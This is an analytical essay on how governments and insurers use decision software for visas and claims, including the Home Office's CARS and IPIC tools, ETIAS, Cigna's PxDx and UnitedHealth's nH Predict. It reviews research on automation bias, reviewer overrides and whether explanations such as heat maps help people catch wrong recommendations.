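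### What replaced the streaming tool

The Home Office replaced the colours with a measure of complexity. At first, staff checked four criteria by hand: previous travel, steady employment, a stay of less than a month, and a trip costing no more than 10% of the applicant's yearly income. If the applicant met at least three, the application went to a junior decision-maker. Otherwise, it went to a more senior one. In October 2021 the department brought back a list of nationalities that could face closer examination. The following month it introduced the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS), which automated part of the sorting.

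*An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023) found improvements. CARS had routed 96 of 100 sampled applications correctly. In 81 of the 100, inspectors saw no sign that the routing had influenced the decision. In the other 19, the officer had mentioned the routing in what staff called standard wording. One manager said that the routing "doesn't influence the decision as much as it used to", which is encouraging but suggests that some influence remained.

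Applicants still paid the same fee, but some waited longer for a decision. Of the applications that arrived on 1 November 2022, the Home Office decided 92% of the non-complex ones within 15 working days, but only 50% of the complex ones. For applications that a junior decision-maker had passed to a senior one, the figure was 30%. A delay could cause someone to miss a funeral even if the Home Office never refused her a visa.

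CARS also used 41 risk profiles, covering 21 nationalities, to label applications complex. One profile matched everyone of a certain nationality who applied for a six-month visa at a particular place. Its justification was that about 6% of people who fitted it had claimed asylum after getting a visa. The other 94% or so were likely to be delayed because of what the 6% had done, and the profile didn't specify a check that might clear them.

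At one office, officers could refuse an application from a nationality with specific risk profiles without doing the extra checks the profile called for, but had to do those checks before approving one. Approval therefore took more work than refusal, which is almost the reverse of the Canadian rule. An officer who had already decided to refuse an applicant could skip a phone call that might have confirmed the applicant's job.

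CARS was still in use for visit visas in October 2024, when a minister told Parliament that neither it nor the streaming tool used AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Visas* (2024). A short list of yes-or-no questions had caused the trouble. In April 2025 the Home Office extended complexity routing to refugees' relatives applying to join them in Britain, according to its *Complexity application routing solution* (2025).

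### How ETIAS would divide the work

ETIAS, the EU's planned travel authorisation, would let software finish far more cases than either the Canadian or the British system. The software would check each application against the screening rules, police and migration databases and a watchlist, and approve every application without a match. If something matched, staff at a central unit would have up to 12 hours to check whether the record really concerned the applicant. If it didn't, the application would be approved automatically. Otherwise it would go to a national unit for manual processing. The regulation normally requires a decision within 96 hours, but allows longer if the unit needs more information or an interview.

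Because the national unit must assess each case individually, ETIAS would not let software refuse anyone either. But the Canadian, British and EU systems divide the work very differently:

| System | What software can finish | What staff do | Use of nationality or country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's visitor visa triage | Eligibility of routine applications | Decide eligibility for the rest, and make every final decision | Separate models for China, India and all other countries |
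| UK streaming tool, 2015–2020 | Nothing | Decide every application after seeing its colour | Part of the risk rating |
| UK complexity routing, since 2020 | Nothing | Decide every application, at a junior or senior grade | Risk profiles for listed nationalities since 2021 |
| ETIAS, not yet running | Applications without a match | Check matches and decide the remaining cases | May be one of several characteristics in a screening rule |

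ETIAS has a clearer legal safeguard than the streaming tool had, but its staff would see only applicants for whom the software had found a match, so their mix of cases would be even more lopsided than in Canada. An official who reviews matches all day may forget how many of these applicants are innocent.

The screening rules could also repeat the problem of countries A and B. The regulation lets the EU define risk partly by statistics showing that a group of travellers has unusually high rates of overstaying or refused authorisations. Refusals are weaker evidence than overstays because they record what officials decided rather than what visitors did after they arrived, and officials would have looked at many of those travellers only because a screening rule picked them out. The EU still has no launch date for ETIAS, so it has time to leave refusals out of the statistics or to compare them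 with decisions on a random sample of travellers who matched no rule.

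## Making it possible for reviewers to disagree

However an office divides its cases, the officer usually receives a file with a flag, score or summary from software, or at least knows that the software declined to approve it. She protects applicants only if she can tell when the software is wrong and then acts on it. Most evidence on whether reviewers do this is discouraging, though it is more mixed than critics of human oversight sometimes suggest.

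### What a reviewer is worth

In the invented visa office, software flags 1,700 applications, 800 correctly and 900 falsely. An officer who lifts 70% of the false flags leaves 270 wrongful refusals, while one who lifts 20% leaves 720. Officers also lift some correct flags. If each of these officers lifts 10% of them, each gives visas to 80 ineligible applicants.

| What happens to flagged applications | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful approvals | All errors |
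|---|---|---|---|
| Office refuses them all | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Officer lifts 20% of false flags | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Officer lifts 70% of false flags | 270 | 80 | 350 |
| Office approves them all | 0 | 800 | 800 |

The less effective officer spares 180 people compared with automatic refusal, but she makes exactly as many errors as an office that ignored the flags and approved everyone. If a review costs £30, approving everyone would save the £51,000 spent on her 1,700 reviews.

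To put a value on a reviewer, let *r* be the share of false flags she lifts and *s* the share of correct ones. With *R* and *A* as the costs of a wrongful refusal and a wrongful approval, and *c* as the cost of a review, she saves the following compared with automatic refusal:

900*rR* − 800*sA* − 1,700*c*

If both kinds of error cost £3,000, the officer who lifts 70% of the false flags saves about £1.6 million and the other officer saves about £250,000. Approving everyone would save £300,000 without any reviews. If a wrongful refusal costs £9,000 and a wrongful approval £1,000, approving everyone looks even better, and an officer would have to lift about 92% of the false flags to beat it. An office may have good reasons not to approve everyone, since fraudsters would soon notice. But before relying on its reviewers, it should know how good they have to be.

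The number of overrides doesn't show whether an officer is lifting the right flags. The officer who lifts 20% of the false flags lifts 260 flags in all. An officer who lifted 260 flags at random would lift about 138 false ones and 122 correct ones, and would have the same override rate.

### Why reviewers follow bad advice and reject good advice

Automation bias can cause errors of omission and commission, according to *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021). A visa officer makes an error of omission when she approves an application with an obviously forged bank statement because the software didn't flag it. She makes an error of commission when she refuses a flagged applicant even though a letter in the file resolves the issue that was flagged.

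Some of the difficulty reviewers have in disagreeing with AI may arise with any advice, including advice from people. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, who gave doctors diagnostic advice written by people but labelled as coming from either an algorithm or a human. The more expert doctors rated the advice lower when they thought it came from AI, but bad advice made their diagnoses worse whatever the label. Barot suggests that the doctors may have had no chance to form a view before they saw someone else's. Psychologists use the term "anchoring" for the way the first answer a person sees pulls her own answer towards it.

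People also reject good advice. In forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to prefer human forecasts, even when the human forecasts contained up to twice as many errors. An officer who has wasted an afternoon on a false flag may react the same way and dismiss the next flag, even if it is correct.

A reviewer who works with AI can lose the skill she needs to disagree with it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, and in 22% of the colonoscopies they did without it afterwards. This was not a randomised trial, so changes in workload or patients could explain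 some of the drop. The drop is still worrying, because a reviewer whose skills have faded can't provide the independent judgement she was included for.

The job itself can also discourage disagreement. Barot notes that people follow software more closely when they have very little time, and that disagreeing with its recommendation can be risky if others will blame them for it. Managers of the Croydon visa officers mainly checked decisions that departed from the streaming tool's colour, so the officers could have followed the colour to avoid blame, even if they weren't biased.

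### Giving doctors the wrong answer

Researchers can measure automation bias directly by planting errors in the advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) did this with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who worked through six written cases with advice from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the gap on those cases was about 23 percentage points.

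All 44 doctors had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and they were free to ignore its advice. But the trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may come from doctors missing out on good advice rather than being misled.

An older psychiatry experiment by Jacobs and colleagues helps with this because it included decisions made without any recommendation. Clinicians chose treatments for fictitious patients. According to Barot, they did about equally well with and without the system's recommendations, and worse than the system alone in both cases. When the system was wrong, they did worse than clinicians who had no recommendation, and its good advice didn't help enough to make up for that.

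Experience partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to about 45%. If a hospital assigns its newest doctors to check the software, it is therefore relying on the doctors most likely to follow a wrong suggestion.

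The effect was much smaller in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach and colleagues, 2025). Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The AI improved their performance overall, but wrong advice overturned initially correct estimates at a rate of 7%. The effect may have been smaller because the experts had already committed to an answer, but estimating a percentage is also very different from rating a mammogram.

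### When the recommendation discriminates

Lawmakers often expect the reviewer to stop discrimination as well as mistakes. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this expectation on 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

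The researchers had 528 members of the public act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for performance at a job. They also played a game in which they received money and chose how much to pay back, which stood in for repaying a loan. Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned money according to how one of the chosen applicants had done.

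One group of professionals decided alone. Another had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third had advice from a "generic" AI that used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned this group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

In a conference abstract, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that the professionals followed the fair AI and the discriminatory one at the same rate, 55%. Someone choosing by coin toss would have agreed with the AI half the time, so the professionals barely relied on it. Most of them would have earned more by following either AI every time.

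Even so, the AI's bias affected decisions. Professionals deciding alone slightly favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians. This can happen even when professionals often disagree with the AI, because overrides remove discrimination only if they fall mainly on the discriminatory recommendations. Here they didn't, so a small bias remained.

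Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. A reviewer can therefore disagree often and still be a poor safeguard. The experiment was artificial, with typical earnings of about €4 to €6 and no real careers or loans at stake. But interviews with 13 participants suggest that reviewers might be even worse safeguards in real workplaces, because participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override the algorithm, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

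Reviewers in a University of Washington experiment were much more compliant. As HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes, participants picked three of five candidates to interview in each of four rounds. Four of the five were equally qualified, and names or affiliations signalled their race. Participants had no AI advice in the first round, and unbiased, moderately biased or severely biased advice in the others. They followed the severely biased advice about 90% of the time. They were online volunteers, not recruitment professionals, and the researchers wrote the recommendations themselves to control the bias. The gap between 55% and 90% is a good reason not to assume that one office's reviewers will behave like another's.

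### Whether people can do the job at all

Green draws a stronger conclusion from this kind of evidence. After examining 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms, Green argues that people can't reliably do what any of them ask. Twenty of the policies restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

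Requiring some human involvement invites rubber-stamping. Giving people discretion doesn't solve the problem, because they use it badly. London police officers judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override algorithms that recommend releasing defendants before trial, and many are harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. Definitions of meaningful involvement usually include the power to override, which those judges already have.

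Green also argues that if people can't catch the software's errors, a law that relies on human oversight makes bad software look safe and lets the supplier and the agency blame a front-line worker when something goes wrong. Green would therefore require an agency to justify its use of software in writing and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would have to review and approve this justification before the agency could use the software.

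The best counterexample comes from child welfare in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a tool scores reports of possible neglect or abuse. A fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores for a time. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022) found that following the tool alone would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the shares of Black and white children whose families were investigated, compared with nine points under the workers' decisions.

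Green mentions the first of these studies only in passing. It deserves more weight, because it involved staff making real decisions. The workers also knew things the score left out, such as what the caller had alleged. Many experiments give participants only a few facts about a stranger and a number from a machine, which is a poor test of someone who can read a whole file or telephone the applicant.

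The evidence on judges can also be interpreted in different ways. A judge who detains someone whom the algorithm would release may be making a mistake, or may value preventing crime more highly. Treating Black and white defendants differently when they have the same score is much harder to defend.

An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine takes a middle position, arguing that oversight sometimes works and often fails, so the law should require tests of it. This is close to Green's view, since Green also wants evidence before an agency relies on a reviewer. It seems right that nobody should assume people can oversee algorithms, though the research does not show that they cannot. The remaining disagreement is about tools whose reviewers nobody has tested. Green would keep them out of use, which is sensible for asylum refusals but probably excessive for software that sorts the post.

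### Cigna's bulk denials

ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) describes an extreme case of hurried review. The American health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx, which compared each procedure with a list of diagnoses for which the company would pay. If the procedure and diagnosis didn't match, the claim went to a company doctor, who could sign denials in batches. According to internal documents, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

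That is about 100 hours of work for 300,000 decisions. At the same pace, an officer in the invented visa office could finish all 1,700 flagged applications in 34 minutes.

Cigna disputed the account. It said PxDx was simple code-matching technology, not AI, and sped up payment for routine procedures. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't stop anyone from getting care. Patients sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of their case go ahead. That ruling doesn't establish that Cigna broke the law.

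The average also doesn't show that any particular denial was wrong, because some mismatches may have been obvious. But if the reported time is accurate, the doctors can't have considered patients' individual circumstances, so they signed off on PxDx's results as licensed doctors without using medical judgement.

### Lokken and nH Predict

Gene Lokken, 91, fell at home in May 2022 and broke his leg and ankle. He had a UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plan, a private alternative to ordinary Medicare. That July the company stopped paying for his care in a nursing facility, saying he could safely leave. He and his family lost several appeals and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died almost a year later.

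His estate and another patient's sued in November 2023. They alleged that UnitedHealth used a tool called nH Predict to decide when to cut off payment, according to Payerchin's *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*. The tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients, and predicts how much care the patient should need. UnitedHealth denied using the tool to decide coverage. It said the predictions helped staff tell families and providers what care a patient might need, and that coverage decisions followed Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

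The lawsuit's best-known claim is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. This figure is based on appeals. According to the complaint, patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time, but only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If 100,000 patients received denials and 200 appealed, more than 180 would win, and nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so 90% is probably too high as an error rate for all denials. Still, such a high reversal rate among the denials that were checked suggests that the original review missed a lot.

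Whether staff could reject a prediction matters more here than how accurate the tool was. In *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* (2023), Ross and Herman of the news site STAT reported that managers wanted patients' stays to end within 1% of the predicted number of days. The lawsuit alleges that staff who departed from the predictions risked discipline or dismissal. If so, the job required staff to follow nH Predict, however the company described the tool.

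No court has ruled on whether these allegations are true. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims, mainly because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the breach-of-contract claims continue. UnitedHealth's plan documents had said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the case may depend partly on whether they did. A 2026 disclosure order requires UnitedHealth to hand over evidence. The company's internal records could show how often staff departed from the predictions and what happened to those who did.

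### The Home Office's IPIC tool

The British Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, or IPIC, to recommend which immigration action staff should consider next. It applies rules that include or exclude records, then returns cases in order of priority. In a freedom of information ruling, the Information Commissioner's Office quotes the department as saying that a member of staff accepts or rejects each recommendation and that there are no targets for either. The department also says that IPIC only makes recommendations and doesn't profile people.

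Officials have to explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one. Privacy International, a campaign group that obtained training materials and other documents, says this pushes them towards accepting. The recommendations can concern deportation, bail conditions and cases under the scheme for EU citizens who settled in Britain before Brexit, so a careless acceptance could do great harm.

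In August 2025 the group sent the ICO a 94-page complaint about IPIC and a tool for reviewing the electronic monitoring of migrants. According to Computer Weekly, the group alleges that "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. This remains an allegation. The ICO's freedom of information ruling concerned what the Home Office had to publish, not whether its staff review recommendations properly. In October 2026 Chiusi still described the tool as opaque.

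The Home Office could use officers' explanations for overriding flags to improve its rules, but writing them takes time, which gives officers a reason to accept flags instead. In the invented visa office, the officer who lifts 70% of the false flags and 10% of the correct ones makes 710 overrides. If each explanation takes five minutes, she spends 59 hours writing them, or nearly eight working days, while a colleague who accepts every flag spends none. This incentive remains even without acceptance targets if both officers have the same number of files to finish.

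### Changing the order and the effort

An office can reduce anchoring by hiding the software's output until the officer has recorded a provisional decision. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists reading animal X-rays. Radiologists who recorded their own findings first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether the AI was right or wrong. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who gave their opinion first did slightly worse than those who saw the AI's opinion first.

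So judging first makes people more independent, but it doesn't necessarily make them better at telling good advice from bad. The extra independence is worthwhile when the software is often wrong, as it is for flagged applications in the invented office. When the software is very accurate, it could cause more errors than it prevents.

It is also hard to apply to summaries. A caseworker who reads the whole asylum transcript before opening the summary protects herself against the summary's omissions, but gives up the time it was supposed to save.

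It is easier to make agreeing and disagreeing take equal effort. The screen can show "agree" and "disagree" as equally prominent options with no default, and ask for a short reason either way. A reason for agreeing should name something in the file other than the flag, such as the page of the bank statement that supports refusal. Otherwise officers will paste in a stock sentence, as they seem to have done with the "standard wording" about routing in CARS. There is little direct evidence on how much these changes would affect immigration decisions. Allegheny's staff overrode wrong scores even though they needed approval, so extra effort doesn't always stop people from disagreeing, but an office gains nothing by discouraging disagreement.

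### Time and training

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of slowing people down: making them decide before seeing the AI's answer, wait for the answer, or ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on the AI's wrong answers more than simply showing an explanation did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. An office that judges its software by staff satisfaction could easily remove the feature that protects applicants.

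A minimum time per file would prevent reviews as quick as Cigna's reported 1.2 seconds. In the pathology study, time pressure didn't make automation bias more frequent, but it seemed to make the effects of that bias more severe. Software can enforce a minimum by keeping the buttons inactive until the time is up, though it can't make the officer read the file. Her workload also has to allow for the minimum. If it is 18 minutes and her daily target is 75 files, meeting the target would take 22 and a half hours.

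General training about AI has not reliably helped people reject bad recommendations. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of it and still followed planted errors. In the psychiatry experiment, clinicians who knew more about such systems were less likely to follow recommendations, including correct ones. In the experiment that The Parliament Magazine describes, people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

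Telling people where the software fails looks more promising. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), 225 participants classified reviews, satellite images and birds. Descriptions of the AI's weaknesses helped them spot its failures, and could also lead them to rely on it more where it was strong. For a visa officer, "this tool wrongly flags 60% of self-employed applicants" would be much more useful than "remember that AI can make mistakes". She also needs to find out later which of her overrides were right, feedback that the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study said they lacked.

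### Authority and caseloads

No interface will help an officer who expects trouble for disagreeing with the software. It also matters what managers hold her responsible for. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports that students in a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This is an old laboratory result, but it supports the view that managers should judge whether a decision was sound, and never how closely it matched the software.

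Organisations could check agreements and overrides at the same rate, and protect reviewers who gave a reasonable justification for an override, even if it later proved wrong. Senior staff also need the power to change a tool that officers keep overriding for the same reason. Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) argue in *Crediting Humans* that people in the loop shouldn't be liable for a result they don't have the means to influence. An insurer's doctor who may lose her job for departing from a prediction is in this position.

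Caseload limits have the least direct evidence behind them, but the other remedies depend on them. At 18 minutes a file, the 1,700 flags in the invented office need 510 hours, or 68 working days for one officer. If the office can spare only 30 days, it can cut each review to about eight minutes and hope that officers still notice when the software is wrong. Or it can raise the score at which the software flags an application until only 750 files are flagged, few enough for officers to read properly. More ineligible applicants would then get visas without being flagged, but the office would have made that choice openly. With eight-minute reviews, the harm would be hidden among the wrongful refusals.

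## Explaining the software's output to the person who decides

An officer with the time and authority to disagree with a flag still has to work out whether it is wrong. Designers often try to help her by explaining what produced the flag. A good explanation helps her accept correct flags and reject wrong ones. Researchers call this appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes two ways of falling short: over-reliance, when people accept wrong advice, and under-reliance, when they reject correct advice. An explanation that made officers trust every flag more would reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance.

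### Five ways to explain one score

Suppose a tool scores visa applications by adding up points, and flags any application with five or more. A self-employed baker who wants to visit her sister scores six:

| Fact about the baker | Her points | Average points of all applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No previous travel | 2 | 0.8 | +1.2 |
| No letter from an employer | 3 | 0.6 | +2.4 |
| Trip costs more than 10% of yearly income | 2 | 0.6 | +1.4 |
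| Close family staying at home | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | 6 | 1.5 | +4.5 |

This model is simple enough to read directly. The officer sees that the missing letter added three points. She also knows that the baker has no employer, and the file contains nine years of tax returns from the bakery. She can therefore identify the mistake and work out that without those three points the score would be three, too low for a flag.

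Many models are too complicated to read like this, so designers add a **feature attribution**, which estimates how much each fact raised or lowered the score. SHAP, a common method, divides the gap between this applicant's score and the average score among the facts, as in the last column. It adds the facts in every order and averages the change each one makes. Another method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the results.

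Attributions can mislead when facts interact. Suppose a different model adds four points only if an applicant has neither previous travel nor an employer's letter. If we start with an applicant who has both and remove them one at a time, the first removal changes nothing and the second adds four points. SHAP averages over the two possible orders, so it gives each missing fact two points. An officer who then finds the letter might expect the score to fall by two, but it would fall by four.

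For images, designers often use a **heat map** (or saliency map), which colours the areas that most affected the output. If a tool flags the baker's bank statement as a forgery, the map might highlight the bank's stamp. The officer then knows where to look, but not whether the tool reacted to the stamp because it was blurred or because it was unfamiliar.

The software can also show **similar past cases**. If it shows five applicants like the baker, four of whom the office refused, the officer may notice that those four were unemployed rather than self-employed. This method works badly if the office decided the old cases wrongly. *The human-AI relationship in decision-making* (Ferreira and Monteiro, 2021) describes CheXplain, a prototype that shows physicians contrasting chest X-rays. Its designers found that physicians often cared less about how the software had processed the image than about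 information from outside the image that would justify a diagnosis.

Lastly, the software can report **calibrated uncertainty**. For example, it might show that only 45% of past applicants with six points merited refusal. This doesn't help the officer find the mistake about the letter, but she learns that a flag at this score is wrong more often than right.

### Readable models or well-tested ones

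In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that organisations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of attaching explanations to unreadable "black boxes". An explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it matches the model on 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and the reviewer can't tell which those are.

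An explanation can also match a model's outputs while being wrong about their cause. Most tools that predict rearrest use age and criminal record, but not race. Because both correlate with race in American data, an explanation based on race could match such a tool's predictions fairly well. A judge who read it would wrongly conclude that the tool used race.

Rudin disputes the common assumption that readable models are less accurate, at least for data made up of meaningful facts such as age or number of previous offences. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict rearrest, has more than 130 factors, and its owner keeps the method secret. An algorithm called CORELS found three rules that were about as accurate as COMPAS on records from Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous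 offences, and for anyone with more than three. A judge can see that these rules predict an arrest for every 18-year-old man, and can object to that.

CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises:

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

Here λ is the accuracy that the designer would give up to shorten the list by one rule. If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if that rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point.

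A readable model also shows what it leaves out. COMPAS does not use the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. Using fewer facts also reduces typing errors. If staff mistype 1% of entries at random, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker rule would make organisations report how accurate readable alternatives are. Rudin also addresses the objection that people could game a readable model, replying that a model open to gaming was probably badly designed. An office can also let its officers read the rules without publishing them, as Canada's immigration department does.

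Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, share Rudin's doubts about explaining black boxes. They argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to build trust, make decisions transparent or reduce bias when a clinician is deciding about one patient. Their remedy differs from Rudin's. They want developers to test models rigorously, both where they were built and elsewhere, and they caution against requiring explainability. *To explain or not to explain?* reports a similar argument, that clinicians care more about whether a system is accurate and well tested than about how it works. It also warns that clinicians may mistake an explanation based on correlations for a statement about causes.

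Rudin's argument is strongest for data that fits in a table. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains with images and that "readable" is harder to define for them, though some image models can still be partly readable. A mammogram or a 50-page asylum interview is much harder to reduce to a few points than a visitor's travel history. Many organisations also lack the expertise to build readable models.

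The main weakness of relying on testing is that it gives averages, while a reviewer decides individual cases. Suppose a black box is wrong in 6% of cases and reviewers catch 10% of its errors, leaving 5.4% of cases wrong. Suppose also that a readable model is wrong in 8% of cases but reviewers catch 40% of its errors, leaving 4.8% wrong. If reviewers wrongly change equally few correct answers with either model, the less accurate model leads to better decisions. This depends on whether readability helps reviewers catch errors, which an office can test. For sorting simple visa applications, an office should at least try a readable model first. For reading scans, Ghassemi and colleagues' emphasis on testing seems more practical.

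### Heat maps in hospitals

The best-known test of whether explanations protect clinicians from bad advice is the randomised experiment in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023). Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused the respiratory failure.

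Everyone assessed two cases without AI and then six with it. Three of the six came with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps. Alone, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time, and the AI changed this as follows:

| AI predictions | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 points |
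| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Clinicians who saw heat maps with the biased predictions did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The heat maps may have helped, but the experiment shows that most of the harm from the biased predictions remained.

Some of these heat maps should have been a clear warning. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia. In one case the map highlighted areas outside the lungs, and some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. To catch the error from the map, they had to understand what the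 colours meant and then act on it.

Readers who take a strange heat map seriously can also go wrong. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes two scans that readers first judged benign and the AI called malignant. In one, the AI was right, but seven of the eight readers thought the heat map highlighted the wrong area, and seven kept their benign diagnosis and so missed a cancer. In the other, the AI was wrong, six readers thought the map was misplaced, and six kept their benign diagnosis, avoiding a false alarm. The researchers picked these cases as examples of mistakes, so the cases don't show how often this happens.

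The underlying problem may be that a heat map contains little information about whether the output is right. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two models on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the models' positive findings were false. On a set of Stanford findings that radiologists had also marked, the heat map's most strongly highlighted point was in the right place no more than 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for radiologists.

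The researchers then measured how strongly each map focused on the chest rather than the rest of the image. When one correct and one false finding were compared at random, the correct one had the more focused map 48% to 62% of the time, depending on the model and hospital. Most of these results were close to the 50% expected by chance. The model's own confidence was higher for the correct finding 61% to 69% of the time. Adding the heat maps to a confidence-based warning system barely helped, and for one model in Hanoi it made the system worse. That model's more focused maps had accompanied wrong findings slightly more often than correct ones at the original hospital, but in Hanoi they more often accompanied correct ones.

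No clinicians took part in this study, and a radiologist might see things in a heat map that this measure misses. The study is still a good reason not to assume that an explanation that worked at one hospital will work at another. A model's confidence is the better warning signal, though a modest one. Keeping only the more confident half of one model's findings in Hanoi reduced the share that were false from 57% to 42%.

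### When explanations persuade

Written explanations can be easier to understand than heat maps, but they can also make wrong answers more convincing. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a language model. Adding an explanation made people rely more on the answer whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers if the explanation contradicted itself, but only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did.

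Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge used-car prices with AI advice based on both photographs and technical specifications. Some participants also saw the AI's separate conclusions from each source. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time both when these conclusions agreed and when they disagreed. Agreement therefore did not indicate whether the advice was correct, but participants who saw it followed the advice more. Seeing disagreement had no clear effect on their decisions.

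Explanations in words improved accuracy in that experiment. This can happen without people getting better at spotting errors, because following advice that is right 75% of the time helps anyone who would be right less often alone. An officer wouldn't get the same benefit from flags that are right only 47% of the time.

Some of the evidence is more encouraging. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes one in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. In 11 of the studies, clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence reasonably well, though three of these also reported some over-reliance or similar biases.

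A likely reason for the mixed results is that some explanations take more effort to check than others. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites earlier research finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking an answer take less effort than accepting it blindly. For example, "the bank statement on page 14 covers only two months" takes a few seconds to check, while "the applicant's finances appear weak" could take half an hour.

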